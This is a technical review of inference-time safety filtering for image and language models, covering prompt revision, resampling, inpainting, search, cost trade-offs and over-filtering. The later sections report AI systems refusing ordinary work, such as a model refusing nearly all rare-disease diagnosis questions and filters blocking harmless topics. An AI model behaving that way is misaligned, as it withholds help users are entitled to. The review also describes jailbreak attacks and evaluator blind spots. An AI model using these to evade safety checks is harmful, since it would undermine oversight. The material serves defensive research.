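The prompt "a Japanese woman reading by a window" contains no sexual content, so a text filter should pass it. But Peng, Tang and colleagues cite evidence that the words "Japanese" and "Asian" can trigger sexual images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 because of associations in its training data. An evaluator has to check the generated image to catch these cases.

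*ART* (2024) searched systematically for such failures by having a language model write harmless-looking prompts and generating five images from each. These prompts produced unsafe images at rates that varied with settings such as resolution, with no clear pattern. The risk from the same prompt also differs between generators. *InGuard* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, reports that sexual prompts from I2P, a common set of risky prompts, produced pornographic images 3.2% of the time with one current model and 16.5% with another.

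Checking only the text can also spoil harmless requests. A cautious rewriter might turn "a medic bandaging a soldier's bleeding arm" into "a medic talking to a soldier", even if the original prompt would have produced an acceptable picture. In a later comparison, POSI, a rewriter that never sees the image, changed about 74% of 3,000 ordinary photo captions.

### Iterative Prompt Refinement

Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, use a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, as evaluator and reviser. The method, IPR, has four steps:

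1. **Generate.** The image generator produces a picture from the user's prompt.
2. **Inspect.** The vision-language model receives the original prompt and the latest picture.
3. **Decide.** It outputs either "keep", which returns the picture and ends the process, or a new prompt.
4. **Repeat.** The generator draws a picture from the new prompt, and the process returns to step 2 until it reaches a limit.

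If the picture of the woman reading contained nudity, the new prompt might be "a Japanese woman in a wool sweater reading by a window".

When IPR reaches the limit, it returns the last picture without checking it. A safety system should check that picture and use a fallback if it fails. The reviser also has no record of earlier rounds, so it may propose a rewrite that has already failed.

To train the reviser, Jeon and colleagues generated a picture for each of 3,390 I2P prompts and had GPT-4.1 choose between keeping it and rewriting the prompt. They released these examples as a dataset called ToxiClean-IT and fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for how much each rewrite improved the picture's reward:

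R = (1 − Q16 score) + β × CLIP score

The first term rewards safety and the second rewards a match with the original prompt. Choosing "keep" earned a fixed bonus of 0.3, so the model learned to stop when the expected gain from another rewrite was 0.3 or less.

The test of IPR used 300 I2P prompts, 50 each for sexual content, harassment, self-harm, illegal activity, shocking content and violence. The next table gives the results with Stable Diffusion 1.4. BLIP is another measure of how well the picture matches the text, and higher is better.

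| Reviser | Maximum rounds | Inappropriate images | BLIP score | Runs that ended with "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49% | – | – |
| POSI (text only) | 1 | 24% | 0.2301 | – |
| IPR, 3 billion parameters | 1 | 18% | 0.2329 | 8% |
| IPR, 3 billion parameters | 3 | 13% | 0.2122 | 15% |
| IPR, 7 billion parameters | 1 | 19% | 0.2446 | 37% |
| IPR, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 16% | 0.2385 | 89% |

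IPR beat POSI after a single round, and further rounds made the pictures safer but less faithful to the request. The larger reviser preserved more of the request, but its pictures were slightly less safe. On a second set of prompts, Template Prompts, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 72% to 26% with POSI and to 18% with three rounds of IPR.

The last column shows that the smaller reviser rarely stopped revising. Both classifiers passed 51% of the original pictures, but the reviser kept only 8%, so it rewrote the prompt for at least 43% of the requests even though the first picture had passed. With three rounds, about 85% of its runs reached the limit and ended with a picture it never inspected. Much of the smaller model's gain may therefore come from rewriting nearly every prompt to be safer, with limited use of the picture.

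IPR also works alongside other defences. A *negative prompt*, which lists things the generator should avoid, lowered the share of inappropriate images to 27% on its own and to 10% with one round of IPR. Two more rounds did not lower it further. Safe Latent Diffusion steers the generator away from unsafe content at each step of generation. At its "strong" setting, adding one round of IPR lowered the share from 21% to 9%.

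Q16 was part of both the training reward and the test score, so the reviser may have learned to satisfy Q16 in particular. For this reason, Jeon and colleagues also tested with a different classifier. They show only selected examples for DALL-E 3, the one closed model they tried, so IPR's success rate on a commercial generator remains unknown.

### SPOT

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, try to avoid unnecessary rewriting by searching for a safer prompt that stays close to the original. SPOT needs no training and works as follows:

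1. **Propose.** A language model writes several safer versions of the prompt. Its instructions are to edit only the unsafe parts and keep the people, objects, composition and style.
2. **Choose.** The system picks the version with the lowest penalty, including the unchanged prompt among the options. It can repeat the search from that version.
3. **Generate.** The unchanged image generator draws a picture from the chosen prompt.
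4. **Verify.** A vision-language model scores the picture and accepts it if the risk is at most τ.
5. **Retry.** Otherwise, the system starts again from the original prompt. If every attempt fails, it returns the last picture.

For an original prompt c and a candidate c′, the penalty in step 2 is

d(c, c′) + α × max(0, risk(c′) − τ)

where d measures the difference in meaning, risk is the language model's estimate from the text alone, and α sets the weight of safety. If the original prompt already scores below τ, its penalty is zero, which no other version can beat. This is how SPOT leaves safe prompts unchanged.

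Under the same rule, SPOT never rewords "a Japanese woman reading by a window", however often the picture fails, because the text looks safe. Retrying such a prompt only means drawing new seeds until a picture passes, whereas IPR can change the words in response to what the picture shows.

**The total-variation argument.** The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Lee, Yoon and Kang use it to show how far a generator's outputs must change to become safer. If u(G\*) is the average risk of the original generator's pictures for a prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and u(G) is the average after an intervention, then

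u(G) ≥ u(G\*) − TV(G, G\*)

A method can't lower a prompt's risk by more than the total variation distance between the original and new output distributions, because risk is an average of scores between 0 and 1. To lower a prompt's risk from 0.60 to a target of 0.05, for example, a method must shift the distribution by at least 0.55. A prompt with a risk of 0.03 already meets the target and needs no shift. This supports applying the method only to prompts whose risk is above the target.

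The theorem gives a minimum shift but does not prove that a shift of that size makes the pictures safe. It also does not show that rewriting is better than resampling. If each picture is either safe or unsafe, redrawing until a perfect evaluator accepts one removes all the risk with the smallest possible total variation and KL divergence. Rewriting is useful because it can save many draws when u is close to 1.

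A second theorem bounds average risk by τ if the system replaces every risky prompt with one whose true average risk is at most τ. SPOT only estimates that risk, and it searches a limited number of rewrites, so the theorem describes an ideal version of the method. Step 4 checks the actual picture, but this check is only as reliable as the vision-language model.

**Results.** The tests used three sets of risky prompts (CoProV2, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion) and 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. VALOR is another method that checks the generated picture.

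| Method | Inappropriate, CoProV2 | Inappropriate, I2P | Inappropriate, Unsafe Diffusion | COCO prompts left unchanged | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51% | 36% | 52% | – | 33.42 |
| POSI | 16% | 15% | 19% | 25.9% | 28.49 |
| VALOR | 16% | 18% | 18% | 92.4% | 33.28 |
| IPR | 8% | 8% | 9% | 54.9% | 30.10 |
| SPOT | 4% | 6% | 4% | 97.7% | 33.36 |

SPOT had the lowest inappropriate rate on all three sets and barely affected the ordinary captions. With SDXL, a newer generator, its rates were 3%, 4% and 2%. Four kinds of adversarial prompt raised the rate on CoProV2 from 4% to at most 6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IPR, whose reviser learned only from risky prompts and was not tuned for COCO. But most requests in many applications are ordinary, so it is a serious drawback that IPR changes 45% of them.

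Q16 and NudeNet also did the final scoring here, but SPOT doesn't use them to accept pictures, so these results are more independent than IPR's. SPOT's own check can be much stricter. At τ = 0.05 and without the search for safer wording, it accepted only 4.4% of pictures from CoProV2 prompts, while Q16 and NudeNet pass about half. Among the 1% of candidates whose text looked safest, it accepted 90%. Text scores therefore help decide which prompts to try first, but they can't replace the check on the picture.

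SPOT needed 1.78 attempts on average and ran out of attempts on 3.6% of prompts. In those cases it still returned an image that had just failed the check. Returning a fallback instead might remove many of the remaining inappropriate images.

### Repairing only the unsafe region

Rewriting a prompt produces a new picture, which may lose details that were fine. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) instead repairs the unsafe part of the picture while the generator is still producing it. During the final two steps, when the content is already recognisable, a classifier called the auditor checks the picture for nudity and violence. If it detects either, it marks the riskiest part of the image, and a second model, trained to fill in missing regions safely, generates five possible repairs.

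GuardPaint selects a repair using a small-scale form of constrained best-of-N. It discards repairs that match the prompt poorly or leave visible seams, then ranks the rest mainly by how much they improve the safety score. If no repair qualifies, it keeps the original picture. This avoids a bad repair but returns a picture the auditor has flagged, so a safety system would need to block that picture.

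On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardPaint cut the success rate of one kind of adversarial prompt from 8.25% to 1.94%, and of another from 7.00% to 1.79%. The effect was weaker on FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, where the second kind's success rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. The paper wrongly describes a drop from 5.25% to 3.92% on SDXL as a reduction to "near zero".

The auditor missed 22% of the nude images and 11% of the violent ones in its own test set, and GuardPaint can't repair what the auditor misses. The auditor also has no category for harms such as racist imagery. GuardPaint repairs unfinished pictures, but an operator with black-box access could presumably apply the same idea to finished ones by running a separate repair model.

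### Checking inside the generator

InGuard intervenes further into the generation process, at three points. Before generation, it classifies the prompt as unsafe, risky or benign based on its *embeddings*, the numbers that the generator's text encoder produces from the prompt. It blocks unsafe prompts and allows benign ones. For risky prompts, it changes the embeddings of the words that seem to make the prompt risky, so that the generator can produce a safe version of the request.

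About halfway through generation, InGuard estimates the finished picture. At each step, the generator predicts a direction v that leads from noise to the picture. The estimate is xₜ + (1 − t)v, where xₜ is the current state and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished). A classifier checks this estimate and stops generation if it detects a problem.

*InGuard* compares this design with a conventional filter that checks the prompt before generation and the image afterwards and rejects whatever it flags. The test used 10,000 prompts and five open-weight generators.

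| | No protection | Conventional filter | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rate | 44.3–56.7% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Benign requests disturbed | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

InGuard was about as safe as the filter. Its main advantage was that it interfered with 57.5–73.5% fewer harmless requests, either by blocking them or by noticeably changing the picture's meaning.

The safety rate counts a blocked request as safe, so a system that blocked everything would score 100%. Blocking accounts for much of InGuard's result, because editing the embeddings made only 29.9–67.6% of the originally unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, and the rest needed the later check. The disturbance rate leaves out prompts that looked risky but produced safe pictures, which a cautious system is especially likely to spoil. The test covered pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters,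 and included no comparison with prompt-revision methods such as SPOT.

InGuard and GuardPaint both leave the generator's weights unchanged, but an operator who only receives finished pictures from an API can use neither. The methods differ in access as follows:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Seed selection | The starting noise | Finished pictures |
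| IPR | The prompt | Finished pictures |
| SPOT | The prompt | Finished pictures |
| PNO | The noise and the prompt's embedding | Gradients through the generator |
| GuardPaint | Part of the unfinished picture | Reading and editing intermediate states |
| InGuard | The prompt's embedding | Embeddings and intermediate states |

SPOT needs token probabilities from the two models that score prompts and images. An operator can get these by using open models as the scorers, even when the image generator is closed.

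## What do these methods cost, and when is revising better than resampling?

Best-of-N sampling and refinement both add generator calls, evaluator calls, tokens and waiting time, but in different proportions. Best-of-8 sampling takes eight generator calls and eight evaluator calls per request. The candidates are independent, so a system can generate them all at once, and the user waits little longer than for a single checked answer. Refinement often needs fewer calls, but each call can start only after the previous one finishes.

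Suppose that generating an output takes 4 seconds and checking it takes half a second. As before, the evaluator accepts 5% of unsafe outputs and rejects 10% of safe ones, so it accepts an output with probability p = 0.05u + 0.9(1 − u). A system that generates outputs one at a time until the evaluator accepts one needs 1/p outputs on average.

| Prompt | Method | Generator calls | Average wait | Fallback |
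|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.2 | Eight draws at once | 8 | 4.5 s | practically 0% |
| u = 0.2 | One at a time until acceptance | 1.4 | 6.2 s | none |
| u = 0.9 | Eight draws at once | 8 | 4.5 s | 31% |
| u = 0.9 | One at a time until acceptance | 7.4 | 33 s | none |

Some requests take much longer than average. At u = 0.9, about one in ten needs more than 16 draws, which takes over a minute. A batch of eight avoids such waits, although it finishes only when its slowest candidate does. But on the easier prompt, it uses almost six times as much computation as stopping at the first acceptance.

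The calls also differ in length. If a prompt has 200 tokens, an answer 500 and a critique 100, best-of-8 generates 4,000 tokens, while a draft with two critiques and two revisions takes 1,700. But if the system keeps the whole history, the model has to read 1,400 tokens to write the second revision. Output tokens usually cost much more than input tokens, which is why Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, use output tokens as their main measure of cost.

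### When the evaluator uses up the budget

Checking a finished answer once takes little computation if the evaluator is much smaller than the generator. Methods that check unfinished answers need far more evaluator calls, and *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these calls can take more computation than their benefit justifies. The paper tested Llama 3 8B under an attack that gets around its safety training, with the much smaller Llama Guard 3 1B as the evaluator, and measured computation in TFLOP (trillions of arithmetic operations).

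With about 90 TFLOP of compute, the attack succeeded on about 50% of prompts using best-of-N, 70% using beam search and 80% using tree search. Beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising ones. Tree search explores branching continuations and can look several steps ahead. Both often beat best-of-N on reasoning tasks.

Methods that use an evaluator to choose each token must score a partial answer for every option. With four options per token, a 32-token answer takes 128 evaluator calls, whereas best-of-N makes one call per finished answer. Under a fixed compute budget, these calls leave less computation for generating more candidates.

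Qiu and colleagues conclude that exploring more options makes the search less efficient. Under beam search, going from two options per step to four lowered the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. They measure efficiency as log(limit/computation) divided by the attack success rate, with a limit they set at 500 TFLOP. By this measure, two options score 1.8 and four score 0.8. With a limit of 5,000 TFLOP, four options would score slightly higher than two, so their conclusion depends on the limit.

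The test was also small. The exact rates reported are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests about 32 prompts. The model wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so the test could have missed harm that would appear later in a longer answer. The methods nevertheless ranked in the same order in tests on two benchmarks, where every defence had the same computing budget. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

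| Method | Ai2 Refusals, 200 prompts | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

SAFFRON-1 is a beam search whose reward model scores every possible next token in a single call. It used about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to about 40%, while the best competing method used about 190. But the search requires the generator's most probable next tokens at each step, and the reward model must tokenize text the same way as the generator. Someone with black-box access therefore can't use SAFFRON-1 and can only use methods that check finished answers.

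### Stopping early

A system can decide after each draw whether to draw again, instead of fixing N in advance. If any accepted answer will do, it can stop at the first acceptance. If it also ranks answers by helpfulness, it has to judge whether a better one would justify another draw.

The benefit of each extra draw shrinks quickly. Without ties, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1), so one more draw adds only 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)). *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) weighs this gain against penalties for each sample and for waiting time, and decides after the first batch whether to draw a second. If the penalty were 0.01 per draw and zero for waiting, a single batch of nine would be best.

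The method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) estimates from the scores so far whether a much better answer is likely, which takes negligible time compared with the model calls. The rule in *BEACON* (2025) stops sampling sooner when draws are expensive or the best score is already high, and later when the scores vary widely. Both methods assume that a higher score means a better answer. If a reward model overrates some unsafe answers, stopping early may also make the output safer.

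Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, stop when an answer is good enough, which an ordinary reward model can't establish because it only ranks answers. They therefore train the reward model on choices in which the labeller can also reject both answers. A score of zero then means that an answer is exactly as good as rejecting everything. The procedure is:

1. **Draw.** Generate a small batch, such as 16 out of a total budget of 32.
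2. **Compare.** Check the highest score so far against a threshold.
3. **Stop or continue.** Return that answer if it passes. Otherwise, draw the next batch.
4. **Finish.** If the budget runs out, return the fallback or, where speed matters more than reliability, the best answer found.

For speed, the threshold stays at zero. For reliability, it rises with the number of draws, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be an overestimate. Rho and Lee choose the threshold τ_N so that

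F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

where F(r) is the share of answers scoring at most r on prompts that the model rarely answers acceptably. The left side is the probability that all N draws fail the new threshold, and the right side is the probability that a single draw fails a threshold of zero. On difficult prompts, drawing more therefore doesn't make it easier to pass. In their experiment, the threshold was 0.26 after 4 draws, 0.60 after 16 and 0.75 after 32.

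Rho and Lee tested the method on a sentiment task in which a model with 270 million parameters continued film reviews. A continuation was acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive.

| Method | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold 0 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, reliability setting | 63 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, speed setting | 225 | 73 |

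The reliability setting accepted 70% fewer bad answers but rejected more than seven times as many good ones. Because it accepted fewer answers overall (1,116 instead of 1,749), the share of accepted answers that were bad fell by less than 70%, from 12.0% to 5.6%. The speed setting cut the average time by 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but did not improve reliability.

Most of the gain in reliability probably comes from the stricter threshold, not from splitting the draws into batches. A fairer comparison would give plain best-of-32 the same threshold of 0.75 and a fallback. The task is also very different from safety tasks, where the reward model's errors may be harder to predict.

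### Choosing N from past data

An operator who prefers a fixed N still has to choose it. They could run the system at each N and have people label the results, but this takes many labels. Schweisthal and colleagues' method, BoN-DR, estimates the value of every N from a single dataset. It works with black-box access but requires a record of the true quality of one past answer to each prompt.

For each prompt, the operator draws extra answers, scores them, and finds the share F that score below the labelled answer. If there are no ties, best-of-N is N × F^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw to return the labelled answer, so the operator gives the answer that weight. At N = 4, an answer that outscores 90% of the others gets a weight of 2.9, and one that outscores half of them gets 0.5.

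The estimate for each prompt is

predicted quality of the best-of-N answer + weight × (true quality − predicted quality)

where the last two terms refer to the labelled answer. The first part uses a quality predictor, such as a language-model judge, and the second corrects the predictor's errors. Averaged over many prompts, the estimate is right even if the predictor is poor, provided that the labels are correct. The same extra answers serve for every N.

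Best-of-N results are hard to estimate when N is large. At N = 256, an answer that outscores 90% of the others gets almost no weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the few labelled answers with the highest scores. In a synthetic test, the average width of the 95% confidence interval grew from 0.05 at N = 8 to 0.46 at N = 256.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two ways to choose N. The first picks the N with the highest estimate. The second, more cautious way picks the N with the largest improvement that the data support with high confidence, and returns to N = 1 if no improvement is certain enough. On school mathematics problems, with a reward model that led to reward hacking, the cautious rule less often chose an N that lowered accuracy.

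This "no-harm guarantee" only means that, with enough data, the average quality will probably be no lower than the reference model's. Individual answers can still be harmful. N = 1 is also a poor default for safety because it involves no selection. A safety system should fall back on a configuration the operator already knows is acceptable.

### When revising beats drawing again

After a rejection, the system can draw a new candidate or revise the rejected one. We can compare the two using the earlier repair-and-spoil model, in which a revision repairs an unsafe draft 60% of the time and spoils a safe one 5% of the time. We assume that the evaluator's errors are independent and that the system keeps trying until it accepts an output.

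| u | Resampling: unsafe answers | Resampling: generator calls | Revising: unsafe answers | Revising: generator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 1.4 | 1.7% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 2.1 | 4.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 33% | 7.4 | 7.3% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 85% | 17.1 | 8.0% | 2.6 |

The difference comes from how many unsafe outputs the evaluator has to check. At u = 0.9, resampling produces an average of 6.7 unsafe outputs per request, and revising produces only 1.5. Each has a 5% chance of passing. At u = 0.2, resampling is slightly better, because a new draw is safe 80% of the time and a revision of an unsafe draft only 60% of the time.

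Revising is therefore better when a repair is more likely than a safe fresh draw, or r > 1 − u. With r = 0.6, this means revising when u is above 0.4. The exact break-even point in this example is slightly lower, at 0.34, because some rejected drafts were already safe and revising usually leaves them safe. If a revision costs more than a draw, an operator concerned with cost can divide each probability by the cost of the attempt and compare the results.

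On difficult prompts, revision can match resampling even with a low repair rate. The rate would need to be only 9% at u = 0.9, compared with 74% at u = 0.2.

The advantage shrinks if revision teaches the model to write unsafe answers that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepted 25% of unsafe revisions instead of 5%, revising would leave 17% of answers unsafe at u = 0.9, still half the rate for resampling. At u = 0.2, it would leave 3.9% unsafe, almost three times the rate for resampling.

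When u is unknown, a rejection is itself a reason to revise, because it makes a difficult prompt more likely. In the earlier mix of 90% easy and 10% difficult prompts, a first draw is safe about 90% of the time. After one rejection, almost half of the remaining prompts are difficult, so a new draw is safe only 57% of the time, while a revision would be safe 77% of the time. Even if revision repaired only 20% of unsafe drafts on the difficult prompts, it would give a safe output 59% of the time, slightly more often than a new draw.

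Part of this advantage comes from safe drafts that the evaluator wrongly rejected. If the evaluator also rejects their revisions, the system needs more attempts than the model predicts. The model also uses the same repair rate for every u and every round, but drafts may well be harder to repair when the prompt usually leads to unsafe outputs.

### What the experiments found

Several studies have compared sampling answers independently (*parallel sampling*) with generating a chain in which each answer builds on earlier ones (*sequential sampling*). Most used reasoning tasks with a correct answer, not safety tasks, and their results conflict.

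Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that parallel sampling did better on competition mathematics and programming. They tested Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and investigated three possible explanations:

- **Selection.** Parallel sampling picks among all its answers, while a chain usually returns the last one. Picking among a chain's answers in the same way narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it.
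- **Long inputs.** A chain has more text to read. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a programming problem made no clear difference to accuracy.
- **Too little exploration.** Answers within a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models thought for much less time when an earlier answer was in front of them.

Gu and colleagues consider the lack of exploration a main cause. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, even though it kept failing the same test. In safety revision, staying close to the draft helps when only one sentence is dangerous but hurts when the whole approach is wrong.

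In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) report almost the opposite. Across five models and three benchmarks, sequential sampling did better than parallel sampling in 43 of 45 configurations with the same token budget. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of one set of competition problems with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones.

The different budgets may explain much of the conflict. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers and didn't limit how long the models could think, so their sequential attempts also used fewer tokens. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens. This may be too few for a difficult competition problem, and a sequential attempt can continue unfinished work, while a parallel one has to start again. Sharma and Chopra's mathematics sets are probably also too small for modest differences to be reliable.

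Other comparisons give mixed results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Self-Refine and Reflexion, another method based on verbal feedback, perform worse than repeated sampling when given the same number of tokens, in tests on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *UniT* (2026) finds that refinement improves images more than best-of-N does for the same number of generated images. That comparison excludes the compute used by the evaluators in both methods, and the researchers recommend parallel sampling when waiting time matters most.

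*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes parallel sampling as efficient for easy problems, but once those are solved, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation. This fits the rule for safety that parallel sampling works well where good answers are common. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) argues that the best method probably varies by task, and that earlier comparisons don't tell practitioners which method to use.

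Results from reasoning tasks only partly apply to safety. Many reasoning studies pick the most common final answer, which works for numerical answers but not for free-form advice. Their revision chains also often lack an outside evaluator, so the model has to find its own mistakes. A safety system has an evaluator and accepts any safe answer, which makes both revision and resampling easier than on a problem with one correct solution. But reasoning benchmarks don't measure how often an unsafe answer gets past a fallible evaluator.

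### Combining the two

A system can also draw several candidates and revise each one. In SETS, a method from Chen and colleagues, a model writes several answers, checks each one itself and corrects those it finds wrong, for up to a set number of rounds. It then returns the most common final answer. With a single starting answer, this is a form of Self-Refine, which often stops too early to use a large compute budget. Starting from many answers lets SETS use more of that budget. SETS improved accuracy by up to 10.9% over the alternatives on planning, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

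Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, study when to stop revising an answer and start a new one. Their method, ARR, begins with four answers and repeatedly asks the model to correct each one, or to copy it exactly if nothing is wrong. Because the model revises without randomness and sees only the question and the latest version, once it copies an answer exactly, it would do so every time. ARR therefore keeps that answer and starts a new one in its place. At the end, ARR selects the most common final answer.

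Nearly half of the first revisions changed nothing, so a fixed number of rounds would have wasted much of the budget. On one mathematics benchmark, replacing finished answers with new ones raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.6%, and new answers contributed more than revisions did.

With the same total computation, ARR matched plain sampling with a majority vote on three of five mathematics benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.3 points on the other two. On part of one benchmark, ARR was faster, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per problem against 176.5 for plain sampling. This is because ARR can check the unchanged opening of a revision in large blocks, while plain sampling wrote many answers one after another in each of its parallel slots. The advantage would probably be much smaller with enough hardware to write all the answers at once. When both methods had the same time limit, plain sampling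 reached the same accuracy as ARR with less than half the computation.

Whether ARR beat plain sampling depended largely on the net repair rate, which is the share of revisions that corrected a wrong answer minus the share that spoiled a right one. ARR won by 1.3 points on average where this rate was above 0.25% and lost by 8.7 points where it was negative. A positive net repair rate is a weaker requirement than the rule for safety, because ARR revises every answer and has no evaluator to pick out the bad ones. ARR needs the model's logits, so it doesn't work with black-box access.

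*CoRefine* (2026) uses a model's confidence to determine when to stop refining. It averaged 1.4 to 4.8 rounds, depending on the maximum allowed, and used a quarter to half as much computation as majority voting.

A simple way to combine revising and resampling with black-box access is to draw one answer and, if the evaluator rejects it, request four revisions in parallel. The system returns the first acceptable revision, or the fallback if there is none. With the error and repair rates used above, and assuming the revisions succeed or fail independently, 7.4% of requests at u = 0.9 would get an unsafe answer and 3.2% would get the fallback. This is about as safe as revising one version at a time, and the user waits for at most two rounds, but it takes about 4.5 generator calls on average instead of 2.5. The gain in speed would be smaller if all four revisions tended to miss the same fault.

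## How much harmless output is lost to over-filtering?

A system over-filters when it refuses, replaces or weakens harmless output. Refusals are the easiest loss to notice, but a system that answers every request can still lose a lot of harmless output by replacing or weakening it. The first three examples below use the earlier question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

| Loss | Example | How to detect it |
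|---|---|---|
| A refusal replaces a good answer | The evaluator rejects every answer that names a drug, so the user gets the fallback | Count refusals on harmless prompts |
| A bland candidate beats a useful one | The system returns "ask a pharmacist" although another candidate listed the tablets that interact with ibuprofen | Compare the returned answer with the discarded ones |
| A revision removes needed detail | The reviser deletes the maximum dose because the evaluator objects to doses | Compare each draft with its revision |
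| Answers become more alike | A hundred people ask for a crime story, and nearly all get the same gentle kind | Compare many outputs for the same prompt |

Most studies count only refusals, so they miss the loss when a system makes every answer less helpful. In the ibuprofen example, the refusal had an invented helpfulness score of 0.05 and the detailed answer had 0.80. A filter that refuses 5% of such requests loses about 0.04 in helpfulness per request on average. A reviser that never refuses but makes every answer 0.05 less helpful loses more.

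Ranking by safety score alone makes bland answers and refusals more common. Any consistent ranking also reduces variety. If a harmless prompt has five equally likely kinds of answer and the scorer always ranks them in the same order, best-of-8 returns the top kind 83% of the time, the second 15% of the time, and the other three less than 2% of the time combined. Individual users can't see this loss of variety because each gets a good answer. Returning the first acceptable candidate avoids this loss if the evaluator accepts all five kinds equally often.

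### Random and systematic rejections

If an evaluator rejects 10% of harmless outputs at random, drawing more candidates solves the problem, because the evaluator would reject eight harmless candidates in a row only once in 100 million requests.

But suppose the evaluator's false rejections depend on the prompt's topic. It rejects 95% of harmless outputs on 5% of harmless prompts, and 5.5% of harmless outputs on the rest. Its false rejection rate b is still 10% overall. The table shows how many harmless prompts end in the fallback, assuming all candidates are harmless.

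| N | Random rejections | Topic-driven rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.1% |
| 8 | practically 0% | 3.3% |
| 32 | practically 0% | 1.0% |

At N = 8, two thirds of the prompts on the affected topics still get no answer. Bringing the overall loss below 0.1% would take 77 draws. If the evaluator rejects everything on a topic, more draws don't help, and a reviser can produce an output that passes only by changing the topic.

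A test with one draw per prompt gives 10% in both cases. As with the unsafe rate, distinguishing them requires repeated draws from the same prompts.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors on 70 harmless requests, each matched with a harmful one on the same topic. The main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests when their thresholds were carried over from other data, and still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 after recalibration on similar pairs. These detectors read a model's internal activations, so they don't work with black-box access, but an evaluator that reads text could also block harmless content because of its topic.

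Refusals by a deployed model can be even more concentrated. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 eight sets of biomedical questions. It refused 17.4% of MedQA, which is modeled on the US medical licensing exam, and 99.4% of RareBench, which asks for likely diagnoses of rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text benchmark.

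Difficulty doesn't explain the MedQA refusals. Fable 5 refused or wrongly answered 258 MedQA questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of them correctly. Rewording the RareBench prompts did little to reduce refusals. Of the 1,115 prompts the model had refused, it still refused 1,011 after the clinical framing was removed.

The disease area mattered much more. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic diseases in children, but 48.8% from another, in which the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper gives these as rates under the original wording, but the underlying counts match the reworded run.)

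The RareBench refusals contained no text, which suggests that something blocked the answer before the model wrote it, though not necessarily a separate classifier. A system can avoid refusing a flagged query by passing it to a second model that can answer safely. Anthropic's documentation describes such a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of it in their API results. This fallback could have prevented much of the loss, since Opus 4.8 refused none of the RareBench questions.

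The loss of harmless output can also be small overall but concentrated in certain topics. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused only 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patients. It refused the same conversations when the researchers sent them again, so drawing more samples would not have helped.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

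XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) contains 250 hand-written harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model wrongly flagged 4.8% of these prompts.

*OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that resemble them. It also includes a subset of 1,000 difficult prompts, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts so that a model can't do well by answering everything. The safer models tested tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

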